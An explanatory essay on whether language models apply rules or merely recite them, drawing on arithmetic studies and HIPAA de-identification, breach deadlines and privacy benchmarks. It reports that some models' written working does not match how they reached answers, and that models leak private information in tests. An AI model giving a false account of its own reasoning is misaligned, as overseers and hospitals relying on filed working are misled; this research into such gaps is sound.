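Researchers need a model's weights to swap activity between its components, and a hospital that rents a commercial model doesn't have them. The hospital can still ask the model what the rule is. But if the model correctly gives the 30-day deadline for acting on patients' requests for their records, that is little evidence that it applies the deadline, for reasons explained in a short dialogue from 1895.

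### Accepting a rule without using it

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* describes an argument about a step in Euclid's geometry. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B), but it doesn't yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). Achilles asks it to accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true (C). The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles asks it to accept that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they have reached a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise still hasn't drawn the conclusion.

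The Tortoise has every statement it could need but never infers the conclusion, Z, from them, and adding another statement can't replace that inference. A calculator avoids the problem because the wiring in its adder produces the carry without any statement about addition that must first be accepted.

A language model may have learned a regulation's 30-day deadline from its training text, and a user can also paste the regulation into the prompt. Either way, the model still needs some process that applies the deadline to a request that has waited 31 days and produces the answer "late".

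### A good score or the right working

Yuanshan Li (2025), in *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, asks what we should require in practice before we credit a model with a rule, given that nothing will satisfy Kripke's sceptic. Li calls this requirement the "operational bar". The simplest candidate is a high exam score. In an experiment Li discusses, OpenAI's o1-mini multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2% of the answers right when one number had six digits and the other eight. Li finds it hard to say that such a model knows how to multiply. But a nine-year-old who can multiply four-digit numbers passes the exam, and nobody then tests the child on eight-digit numbers, where most people would make mistakes or lose patience.

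Teachers also ask children to show their working, because a child who uses the right method but slips once has probably understood it. Li doubts that asking for working helps with language models, because their written reasoning is only more output. Li compares trying to correct a mistake in that reasoning to Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise, in which the Tortoise accepts each rule Achilles states but still doesn't draw the conclusion.

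It is reasonable to doubt that a model's written working shows how it reached its answer, since Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 when researchers could find no sign that it had. Children's working can also mislead, because a child may copy the answer from a neighbour and fill in the steps afterwards. Teachers guard against this by setting a fresh problem and checking that the steps lead to the answer. Researchers can do the same with a model by asking it for the rule, giving it new cases, making the cases larger while keeping the rule the same, and checking each written step.

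### From a definition to an example

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% when editing one. When judging whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 27% of the time, although guessing would get only 50% wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

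The researchers named this pattern after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. They argue that short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in few and orderly ways, which is also why a few subtraction problems can expose a child's mistake. If a model can define a haiku correctly and still misuse the idea, asking for a definition is no longer a quick way to test whether it understands the concept.

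Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways, but they did not report scores for a comparison group of people. This matters because many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet couldn't write one. The judging task is less open to this objection, because someone who can define a concept can usually recognise it. The models tested are also old. When models judged examples they had produced themselves, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the newer o3-mini scored 0.03, where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing. However, o3-mini did no better than average on a broader automated test.

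*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about everyday rules. It repeats an earlier study of human judgement with new stories, which appeared online only after the models' training data ended. In one, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy interruptions by pets. A silent guide dog would break the wording of such a rule but not defeat its purpose, while a screeching parrot would do the reverse. If a model judges the new stories as people do, it can't simply be remembering the published answers. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can apply a rule that needs judgement, but it measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about what a regulation requires.

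### The same rule with new numbers

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Barman and colleagues designed one that separates finding a rule from applying it, and gave it to ten open models with 135 million to 70 billion weights.

The researchers paired each of 214 school word problems with a new problem of the same structure. In one original problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Each model receives this problem with the quantities labelled a to d and has to write the formula (a − b − c) × d. In the paired problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. In a separate request, the model receives its own formula and the new quantities and has to calculate the answer, $3,485. The researchers also asked each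 model to solve the laboratory problem directly.

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the new problems directly. When they had to use their own formulas, the larger model scored 86.9% and the smaller one 72.0%. A buyer who saw only the direct scores would have thought the two models handled the general rule equally well.

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on sums of numbers up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Some of the smaller models got A + B right and B + A wrong in about 20% of 50,000 pairs. The researchers then replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, so that 7 might become Y, and told the models which symbol stood for which digit. Accuracy fell sharply, in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's case from 99.81% to 7.51%.

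Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and do not grasp the rule. The failures with reversed sums support this, because anyone who follows the rule of addition treats the two orders alike. The symbol test is less convincing, because a calculator would fail it too. Its adder works only on the code that its keypad sends, and if someone rewired the keys to send a different code, nearly every total would be wrong. Nobody would conclude that the adder didn't add. A person would first translate the symbols back into digits, probably on paper. Models that had learned to write out long reasoning did lose less. A version of Llama 70B trained on such reasoning fell from 68.6% to 40.8% on a score for carrying, while the ordinary version fell from 75.0% to 2.4%. (Another language model assigned these scores, so they may contain errors of their own.)

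### The same rule with larger numbers

Barman's team also enlarged the quantities in their word problems to as many as 13 digits, without changing the formulas. When Qwen3-32B worked from its own formulas, its score fell from 86.9% to 43.5%. It had written a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. Of those 191, it calculated 181 correctly with the ordinary quantities but only 90 with the enlarged ones. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote more than 85% of the formulas correctly.

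These models could evidently state a general rule much more reliably than apply it. The difficulty lay in the calculation rather than in using a formula. Qwen3-32B scored about the same, 45.3%, when it received the same labelled quantities without a formula. The conditions were also severe, because the researchers switched off Qwen's extended reasoning mode, limited answers to 1,024 tokens and accepted only exact results.

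A separate experiment produced something like Kripke's quus in real models. The researchers trained Lucie-7B, a French model, on sums of numbers with up to 30 digits. It got 98.6% of new sums in that range right, but 13.6% when the numbers had one or two more digits and 2.3% when they had three or four more. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got none of the longer sums right. When the researchers gave it information about which column each digit belonged to, it solved 72.9% of the sums just outside its training range and 34.2% of those a little further out. So at least part of its trouble was lining up the digits.

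Yan and colleagues found that some models' accuracy fell for numbers of four to six digits and then recovered for eight to ten. They take this as a sign that the models use different tricks for different lengths. Their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B support only a weaker version of this claim, because the model's accuracy fell from 99% at three digits to 79% at nine and then stayed nearly level up to thirteen.

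### Checking the steps

A model might fail on long sums because it hasn't been told the method. Barman and colleagues therefore put a complete addition procedure in the prompt. It keeps a record of four things: what remains of each number, the carry, and the digits of the answer so far. Each step adds the last digits and the carry, writes the new digit in front of the answer, and deletes the last digit from each number. For 95 + 17, the record goes:

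| Left of 95 | Left of 17 | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 17 | 0 | (empty) |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

Neither number has any digits left to add, so the procedure puts the final carry in front and returns 112. A longer sum requires more steps of the same difficulty.

Qwen3-32B gave the right total for 90 of 100 sums of five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 sums of 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 82 to 0. Qwen wrote out the steps of the procedure correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums. That figure may be too high, because in an appendix the researchers seem to report that no record of the steps was correct, even under more lenient scoring.

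Across all lengths, Qwen produced 594 correct totals, but only 28 of them matched the result of its own steps. When asked for 55,900 + 40,560, for example, it deleted the last digits of both numbers correctly at every step but wrote 0 as each new digit of the answer. Its final record would have returned 100,000, but Qwen gave the correct total, 96,460.

The researchers found a similar gap in geometry, where they supplied a rule, such as a test for whether three points lie on one line, and asked yes-or-no questions. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% of the questions correctly, when guessing would get about half right, but gave a sound derivation for only 17.6%. Nearly all of Qwen3-32B's correct answers came with sound derivations, so a model that writes misleading working on some tasks can still write genuine working on others.

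Giving a model a rule can even lower its score. When Yan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the principles of addition together with worked examples, its score for carrying fell from 74.5% to between 38% and 55%, depending on the prompt.

### What a wrong set of steps leaves open

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) goes too far in concluding that a correct output is not evidence that a model applied a rule. It cites similar results from visual puzzles, where models often produced the right final picture but failed the intermediate steps. But a model would not get 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right by luck, so if Qwen's written steps did not produce the totals, some other process did.

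Barman's result is good evidence that Qwen did not follow the procedure in the prompt, but Qwen may still have used a valid method of its own. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that models add by turning numbers around circles, which requires no separate step for carrying. A model that added this way might write out the column procedure badly and still reach the right total.

The hospital should care about both. If it only wants the date on which a reply is due, any reliable method will do. But suppose it tells the model to go through a checklist before releasing a record, and files the completed checklist as proof of how the model made the decision. If the model reached the decision in some other way, the filed checklist is false, even when the decision is correct.

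The steps may also have helped without being correct. At 35 digits, Qwen did better with the supplied procedure than when it gave the total directly (26%) or worked step by step in its own way (14%). One possible reason is that writing out the remaining digits of both numbers after each deletion, which it did correctly more than 99.9% of the time, made the columns easier to line up.

### Slips and missing rules

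People also fail on long sums. Chomsky distinguished a speaker's *competence*, or knowledge of the language, from *performance*, which also depends on memory, attention and tiredness. Someone who makes a mistake in a 35-digit sum may still know addition. Barman and colleagues accept this in principle. They say that a system that follows a rule may do gradually worse on longer inputs, but they object to sudden collapse.

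A short calculation helps tell the two apart. Suppose a model has the right method but has the same small chance of slipping in every column. If it gets 90% of five-digit sums right, it should get about 0.9⁷, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right, because these have seven times as many columns. Qwen3-32B got 39%. With only 100 sums at each length, that isn't clearly different from 48%, so steady slips could explain most of the decline. They can't explain Llama-3.1-70B's results, since 0.82⁷ is about 25% and the model got none right. Steady slips also can't explain Lucie's drop from 98.6% to 13.6% when the numbers grow by one or two digits.

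Performance should also improve when the system can write down intermediate results. Barman's team gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of up to five simple operations on numbers from 1 to 9. It was right 99.6% of the time when given each calculation alone, but only 27.5% of the time when it had to give the final result at once. When it wrote down each intermediate result, it reached 97.2%, so a test that allowed only final answers would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

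*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that language models explain procedures well but execute them unreliably, and that their errors are unpredictable and have no principled bound. The first claim fits much of the evidence, but the errors are more orderly than the paper claims.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven systems to add numbers with 1 to 100 digits and give "just the answer". As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and every other system except one that could run code. Several other prompts did not help much. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude's and 92.4% of Gemini's. In one, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. In the other, it carries incorrectly where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10.

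GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. It receives digits in groups of three from the left, so at other lengths a shorter group is left over at the end. Carrying mistakes followed a different pattern. If a sum has n columns that add up to 9 or 10, and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, its chance of a correct total is

(1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of all columns are of this kind, so a 75-digit sum has around 15 of them. A model that gets 1% of these columns wrong should get 86% of such sums right, and one that gets 5% wrong should get 46% right. This calculation matched Gemma 3 27B's results well and the other models' results less closely.

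Errors that occur independently and at a steady rate resemble human slips, but a tired person can slip in any column, while these models make errors mostly where 9 and 10 are easy to confuse, as one would expect from a system that estimates whether a carry is coming. That people also make mistakes is therefore only a partial excuse, because the models' errors probably come from the method itself, which works less well near the point where a carry begins.

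### How well newer models calculate

Many of these failures are already out of date. The symbol tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and Barman's team used open models that are far weaker than the best models of 2026. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that when models were asked to multiply four-digit numbers without written working, GPT-5.2 got 33.2% right, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0% and GPT-5.5 98.5%.

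Given GPT-5.5's score, Ni (2026) overstates how often frontier models get short calculations wrong. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* describes their mistakes in elementary arithmetic as routine, and gives the example of a model that ranks 9.11 above 9.9. The paper does usefully distinguish between representing a number correctly and carrying out a procedure on it. A model that can't keep track of the columns in a 60-digit number will fail to add it correctly even if its method of adding is sound.

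The evidence from Bie and colleagues on very long sums covers commercial models released by 2025, so it doesn't establish how well the leading models of October 2026 would do such sums without running code. Language models can do mathematics, and Bie and colleagues note that they have won medals in international competitions and helped mathematicians find new lemmas. Those successes don't show how reliably a model adds 60-digit numbers, though hospitals rarely need to add numbers that long.

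Long records are much more likely than long numbers to cause a hospital trouble. Barman's team gave Llama-3.1-70B lists of numbers and asked whether all of them were positive. They also supplied a procedure, which was to read from left to right and answer "false" after finding a negative number. The procedure helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew. Checking that a patient's name appears nowhere in a record is the same kind of task. A hospital could hide one name at different places in records of 5, 50 and 500 pages and see where its model begins to miss it.

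## Sorting HIPAA into computations and judgements

Some questions that HIPAA raises have definite answers even if a model gets them wrong, such as whether a patient's name appears in a 500-page record. Others require judgement, such as how much of a record an insurer needs to see. A single paragraph of the regulations can raise both kinds. A vendor who says that a model "knows HIPAA" is therefore making many claims at once, and the comparison with a calculator may suit some of them much better than others.

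### Eighteen identifiers

A hospital that wants to share patient data with outside researchers can remove whatever would identify the patients. If it does this properly, HIPAA's privacy regulations no longer restrict the data. The requirements are in section 164.514 of the regulations. The version in force in July 2026, which appears in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, offers two methods. (eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations.)

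Under the Expert Determination method, a person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the analysis. Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier: names; places smaller than a state; dates more exact than the year, together with ages over 89; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; Social Security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; certificate and licence numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints; full-face photographs and comparable images; and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also remove these identifiers for the patient's relatives, employers and household members, and it must have no actual knowledge that what remains could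 identify someone.

Part of the rule about places is a small calculation. A hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code, the five-digit US postal code, only if enough people live in the area those digits cover. Let z be the three digits, and P(z) the population of all the ZIP codes that begin with them, according to current Census Bureau data. The hospital then reports

z, if P(z) > 20,000

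000, if P(z) ≤ 20,000

Three digits have only 1,000 combinations, so an inspector could test a program for this rule on all of them, much as someone could test all 200 inputs to a column of the adder.

But the populations change. The *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists 17 combinations that had to become 000 under the 2000 census. Cook's *Sparsely populated zip codes* (2016) lists 14 under the 2010 census, because five had dropped off and two, 205 and 369, had been added. HHS warns hospitals not to rely on its list if newer data exist, but the old list is still on its website, where a language model may have learned it. If a model had used that list when the 2010 figures applied, it would have released 369 instead of writing 000. A program with the old list would make the same mistake,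 but a programmer could correct it by replacing the table.

### Deadlines that need a judgement first

HIPAA's deadlines also look easy to compute. If unprotected patient records leak, the hospital must notify the affected patients "without unreasonable delay" and no later than 60 calendar days after discovering the breach. For a breach discovered on 2 March 2026, the last day allowed is 1 May.

A program can calculate that date, but the hospital may break the law even before then. If the hospital had all the information it needed by 9 March but waited until 1 May to write to patients, it may have delayed unreasonably.

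People can also disagree about when the 60 days began. The regulations treat a breach as discovered on the first day the hospital knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Suppose an access log had contained suspicious entries since January and nobody had read it. Before a program can start counting, someone has to decide whether a diligent hospital would have read the log.

### Rules, standards and vehicles in the park

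Legal theorists call a speed limit of 55 miles an hour a *rule*, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed a *standard*. The United States Supreme Court tried both approaches for drivers at railway crossings. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was dangerously near had to stop and get out to look. Seven years later, Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be useless or even dangerous, because a hidden train might arrive while the driver was returning to the car. The Court went back to asking whether the driver had taken reasonable care.

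The legal scholar Louis Kaplow described the difference in 1992 as one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or an official gives a standard much of its content afterwards. This matters for computers because a programmer needs the content in advance. (HIPAA's own vocabulary is confusing here. The regulations put the word "Standard" in the heading of general requirements, whether or not they need judgement in this sense.)

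The requirement to disclose only the "minimum necessary" is a standard in Kaplow's sense. Suppose an insurer asks for records before paying for a hip replacement. The surgeon's notes and the scans are probably necessary, and the patient's old psychiatric notes probably aren't. If the insurer wants to know whether the patient tried physiotherapy first, the physiotherapist's notes become necessary too. No list of document types could settle what is necessary for every request, because that depends on the purpose of the request.

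The regulations require hospitals to make some of these judgements in advance. According to eCFR, a hospital must have policies or protocols that limit what it discloses in routine cases. Once it has decided which documents to send with an ordinary hip replacement claim, a clerk or a program can follow that decision. For other disclosures, the hospital must develop criteria and review each request individually. It may not send an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified doing so. A program could block the release of an entire record if no justification was on file, but deciding whether a justification was adequate would take judgement.

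HIPAA also requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to safeguard patient information. Speaking quietly in a shared ward may be enough, while calling out a test result across a full waiting room probably violates the requirement. How much caution is reasonable depends on the room, the information and how burdensome the alternatives would be.

Even rules can be unclear about some cases, a feature the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called *open texture*. His example was a rule forbidding vehicles in a park. It plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought such cases were unavoidable because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in an unforeseen case until it comes up.

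The Safe Harbor list has the same problem. The department wrote "full face photographic images and any comparable images" into the regulations in 2000. Software can now reconstruct a recognisable face from some MRI scans of the head. It isn't clear from the wording alone whether such a scan is a comparable image.

Open texture is a milder problem than the one Kripke raised. His sceptic doubts that anything in a person's past makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57, whereas Hart had no doubt that an ordinary car is a vehicle. Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, thought that even clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He asked whether the park rule would forbid mounting a working military truck on a pedestal as a memorial. HHS gives Fuller some support. Newark clearly counts as a place smaller than a state, but HHS allows a hospital to keep "Newark, NJ" in its intake notes if it isn't clear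 whether the phrase refers to the patient's address, an earlier doctor's office or the site of a car accident.

Many provisions therefore combine a step that a program could carry out with a question for a person:

| Provision | What a program can settle, given the facts | What someone must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit ZIP codes | Whether to write 000 | Nothing further |
| Ages over 89 | Whether to write "90 or older" | Nothing further |
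| Other identifying characteristics | Very little | Whether a description points to one patient |
| Notice of a breach | The last permissible date | When the count began, and whether the hospital delayed unreasonably |
| Minimum necessary | Whether a justification for sending the whole record is on file | How much the purpose requires |
| Expert Determination | Whether an analysis is on file | Whether the risk is "very small" |

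### The former mayor

Suppose a hospital wants to use HIPAA's Safe Harbor method to de-identify a patient's record before giving it to researchers. The patient is a 91-year-old woman in ZIP code 03601. The hospital admitted her with pneumonia on 14 March 2026, and her doctor described her in the notes as the former mayor of a small town.

| In the record | In the shared version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
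| 91 years old | 90 or older | Her age is over 89 |
| ZIP code 03601 | 000 | The 036 area had no more than 20,000 people in the 2000 and 2010 censuses |
| Admitted on 14 March 2026 | Admitted in 2026 | Only the year may stay |
| Former mayor of a small town | Undecided | It may identify her |

The hospital should check the population of the 036 area in the 2020 census. Cook expected the 2010 list to remain accurate, based on survey figures from 2017, but advised readers to use the official count. Writing 000 is safe whatever the count, because the regulations allow but don't require a hospital to release the three digits.

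If the record also contained her year of birth, the hospital would have to hide that too, since anyone could subtract it from 2026 to estimate her age. In HHS's example, the year of birth of a patient born in 1910 and treated in 2010 becomes "on or before 1920". By the same calculation, the former mayor's would become "on or before 1936".

No similar calculation can determine whether a hospital must remove "former mayor of a small town". If the notes named the town, the hospital would have to remove the name, because a town is smaller than a state. Without the name, the description might still fall under the last item on the list, as a unique identifying characteristic. HHS's example of such a characteristic is "current President of State University". HHS also says that describing a patient as a *former* president of the state university would clearly identify the patient when combined with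 almost any other detail, such as age or state. A hospital that knew of that description and left it in would not meet the Safe Harbor conditions.

Describing a patient as a former small-town mayor is like describing her as a former university president, except that a state has many small towns. Suppose a state has 200 of them, each with ten former mayors, and one in fifty of those mayors is alive and over 89. With these invented numbers, 40 people fit the description. But researchers usually know which hospital gave them the data. If that hospital serves only five of the towns, just one person fits, and a list of former mayors on a town's website may be enough to find her.

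These two estimates assume different things about what the researchers know. A privacy officer has to decide which assumption is realistic and whether the hospital has actual knowledge that the description could identify her. HHS defines actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge, and doesn't expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has the skills of a re-identification specialist. So one could argue for keeping the description if the data come from a large region. In a study of pneumonia, the cautious choice is to delete it, because the researchers would lose very little.

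The hospital could avoid the question by deleting every patient's occupation, but that would also remove "farmer" and "nurse", which might ruin a study of work-related lung disease. A program would also have to find the occupations, which is easy if the record has a field labelled "occupation" but harder if a doctor has written "everyone in town still calls her Madam Mayor" in the notes.

Even the computable steps run into this difficulty, because someone or something has to recognise an age, a date or a place in medical notes before the simple rule can apply to it. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. A calculator's adder doesn't need this recognition step because the keypad sends it only digits. HHS requires hospitals to remove recognisable identifiers from notes just as they do from labelled fields.

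### A risk with no stated limit

If the hospital wants to keep the description, it can ask an expert to estimate the risk of identification. Much of the expert's work is calculation. HHS reports an estimate that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code together single out about 0.04% of people in the United States. With the full date of birth and five-digit ZIP code instead, the figure is more than 50%.

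One method experts use is *k-anonymity*, which requires every combination of identifying details in the data to match at least k people. If k is 2, for instance, the data can't include just one woman over 90 who had been a mayor. A program can test whether a table meets this condition, and can widen age ranges or remove details until it does.

But someone has to choose k, and HHS deliberately sets no value for it. HHS also gives no number for a "very small" risk, because the same data can be safer in one place than another. In its example, voter lists are free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so patients may be easier to identify in North Carolina. Some experts put a time limit on their conclusions, because new technology and new sources of data can make old records easier to identify.

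The expert could use a language model to search for public information about former mayors, or ordinary software to calculate the risk. Neither could replace the expert, because the regulations require "a person with appropriate knowledge" to make the determination.

### Who has to comply

HIPAA applies to people and organisations, including the contractors that handle patient records for hospitals and insurers, which HHS calls *business associates*. A vendor that uses its model to process a hospital's records is normally a business associate and needs a contract with the hospital that limits what it may do with the records. A vendor that sells software for the hospital to run itself, and never has access to the records, generally isn't one.

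HIPAA does not regulate the language model itself, which can't sign the contract, train staff, notify patients of a breach or pay a penalty. The same model can be used lawfully at one hospital and unlawfully at another that sends records to the vendor without a contract. "HIPAA-compliant model" is therefore at best shorthand for a claim about how a vendor and its customers use the model.

The vendor can't settle the question with a certificate either. HHS does not require organisations to certify that they comply with HIPAA's security regulations, and it does not recognise certificates from private companies. It can still find that an organisation with a certificate has violated the regulations. The hospital may learn something useful about the vendor's security from a private audit, but the audit doesn't give the model any legal status.

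When HHS proposed new security regulations in January 2025, it also explained that HIPAA requires hospitals and their contractors to protect patient information in the AI training data and models they maintain for covered work. It expected them to consider their AI tools when they assess security risks.

The Safe Harbor condition about actual knowledge is harder to apply. Suppose a model removes the 18 identifiers from the former mayor's record, but writes in its working that she is probably a particular woman from a local news story. If the hospital stores the working and nobody reads it, it is unclear whether the hospital has actual knowledge. HHS wrote its guidance before hospitals used language models, and the guidance describes knowledge as awareness by the organisation. This suggests that the hospital does not have actual knowledge, but it would be rash for the hospital to rely on nobody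 having read a file that staff could have opened at any time.

### Classifying cases that courts have seen

Most of the research on how well models apply HIPAA uses a theory called *contextual integrity*. Helen Nissenbaum, who proposed it in 2004, argued that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the condition under which the sender shares it, such as consent or confidentiality. A doctor may discuss a patient's depression with a specialist to plan treatment, but not with friends at a dinner party.

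In 2024 Wei Fan and colleagues built on this theory in GoldCoin, a framework for applying language models to privacy law, and collected real court cases involving HIPAA. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reused 214 of them. Six models read descriptions of the cases and decided whether HIPAA permitted what had happened, prohibited it or did not apply. The researchers asked for an immediate verdict, and then for one after step-by-step reasoning. For three of the models, they also searched for relevant provisions and added them to the prompt.

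| Model | Immediate verdict | Step-by-step reasoning | With provisions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.8% | 60.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 85.5% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.8% | 67.8% | Not tested |
| QwQ-32B | 70.1% | 88.3% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.3% | 81.8% | Not tested |

DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, with 191 cases right and 23 wrong. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped four models and hurt the other two, so a hospital can't assume that a longer answer is a safer one. With the provisions added, the small Llama model came within three cases of DeepSeek-R1's best score. All the models improved further when the researchers gave them the correct description of the information flow and the provisions that applied. So part of the difficulty is working out who sent what to whom and finding the right part of the law.

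These percentages are less informative than they look because the cases are unevenly divided. Li and colleagues count 86 cases in which HIPAA permitted the disclosure, 19 in which it prohibited the disclosure and 106 to which it didn't apply. (These add up to 211, three short of their total.) A program that always answered "not applicable" would get about half of them right and beat Mistral's immediate verdicts. A model that missed every violation but got everything else right would score about 91%, higher than any model in the table, even though violations are the cases a hospital cares most about.

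Models do sometimes fail this unevenly. On invented cases about the European Union's AI Act, Mistral correctly labelled fewer than 8% of the permitted cases but nearly all of those to which the Act didn't apply. The HIPAA cases also come from published court decisions, so the models' training data may include some of them. The best models of 2026 are well ahead of all six models and may do better, but a new score on the same cases would have the same weaknesses.

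In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to improve a small model's judgement by training it on cases from the same collection. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained in step-by-step reasoning. They first trained it on 5,080 worked answers from DeepSeek-R1 about HIPAA, the AI Act and European data protection law, keeping only answers that passed their checks. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

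The original Qwen model scored 76.7% on the HIPAA cases set aside for testing. The score rose to 86.0% after training on the worked answers and to 88.4% after reinforcement learning. The test used only about a fifth of the 211 cases, and the percentages match a test of 43. On that count, the whole improvement is five cases, and reinforcement learning accounts for one of them.

The reward in this training depended only on the verdict, so the model could earn it by reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about the HIPAA cases, such as who had sent the information. The version trained in general reasoning gave more correct verdicts than the original Qwen (81.4% against 76.7%) but answered fewer of these questions correctly (63.2% against 74.8%). After the full training, both abilities had improved, and the model answered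 79.4% of the questions correctly.

### Knowing a norm and keeping a secret

A hospital would also want to know how a model behaves when it handles patient records. Reciting the "minimum necessary" requirement shows only that the model can produce its wording. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often misused literary and scientific concepts they had just defined correctly, and the same could happen with a legal concept. Correctly classifying a described disclosure as unlawful is harder than reciting the requirement. But a model that can do this may still attach a patient's entire record when a busy clerk asks it to "send the insurer what they need", because the clerk hasn't asked whether anything is unlawful.

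Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, looked for this gap in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They wrote 500 pairs of situations like the two conversations about depression, and trained a probe to tell acceptable situations from unacceptable ones using the model's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe separated them perfectly. But when Llama-3.1-8B played someone who had promised to keep a secret, or who had good reason to share one, it disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 conversations. On cases from PrivaCI-Bench, which cover several laws, the four models leaked private information 10.7% to 22.5% of the time.

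The researchers conclude that the models encode the norms but fail to act on them. The probe's perfect score is weaker evidence of encoding than it seems, because the probe may have learned that "dinner party" usually goes with "unacceptable". When the researchers tried the probe on situations from another benchmark, it scored at most 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That still suggests that the models' activity carries some general information about privacy, but it doesn't show that a model uses this information when it generates text.

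To test that, Wang and colleagues changed the models' activity as they answered. They found separate patterns for the type of information, the recipient and the condition for sharing, and strengthened all three at once. On PrivaCI-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B's leak rate fell from 18.0% to zero and Mistral's from 10.7% to 0.7%, but Qwen's fell only from 16.5% to 12.0%. Llama-2, the oldest of the four, improved slightly on this benchmark, but its leak rate on the other benchmark rose from 23.7% to 43.3%.

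So these patterns can affect what at least some models disclose. However, the PrivaCI-Bench cases in this test involved prohibited practices, so a model that refused to share anything would have scored perfectly. A hospital can't use such a model, because doctors have to share records to treat people. The researchers also report that strengthening three patterns at once can make a model's answers worse in general.

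Other work points to the same gap between answering questions and handling information. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 benchmark, PrivacyLens, in which models' answers to questions about privacy did not reliably predict what they did when carrying out a user's instructions. Leading models of the time leaked private information in more than a quarter of these tasks.

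Their own benchmark concerns information about several people at once, such as a group photograph or a shared calendar. Medical records often contain such information, since a family history describes the patient's relatives. Six of the eight open models they tested scored above 90% at recognising that the information belonged to several people, but seven scored below 74% at identifying the people other than the main subject. A model with this weakness could remove a patient's name under Safe Harbor but leave in her brother's. Five models also scored below 77% when asked whether sharing would be appropriate. The correct answer was always no, so that test could not detect a model that refuses too often.

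The closest test of the vendor's claim would be to give a model a hospital's real records and instructions, then have lawyers examine everything it disclosed. None of these experiments did this. The test would need ordinary requests that the model should fulfil as well as improper ones, because withholding records from a treating doctor can harm a patient.

### Why nobody can build the rest of the calculator

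Engineers could build the adder because everyone already agreed on the sum of any two numbers. The ZIP code rule, the age limit and the last date for a breach notice also have agreed answers once someone has supplied the facts. A short program can apply all three rules, and an inspector can read it. The vendor's comparison with a calculator therefore describes these tasks fairly, but it doesn't show that a language model performs them as a calculator would.

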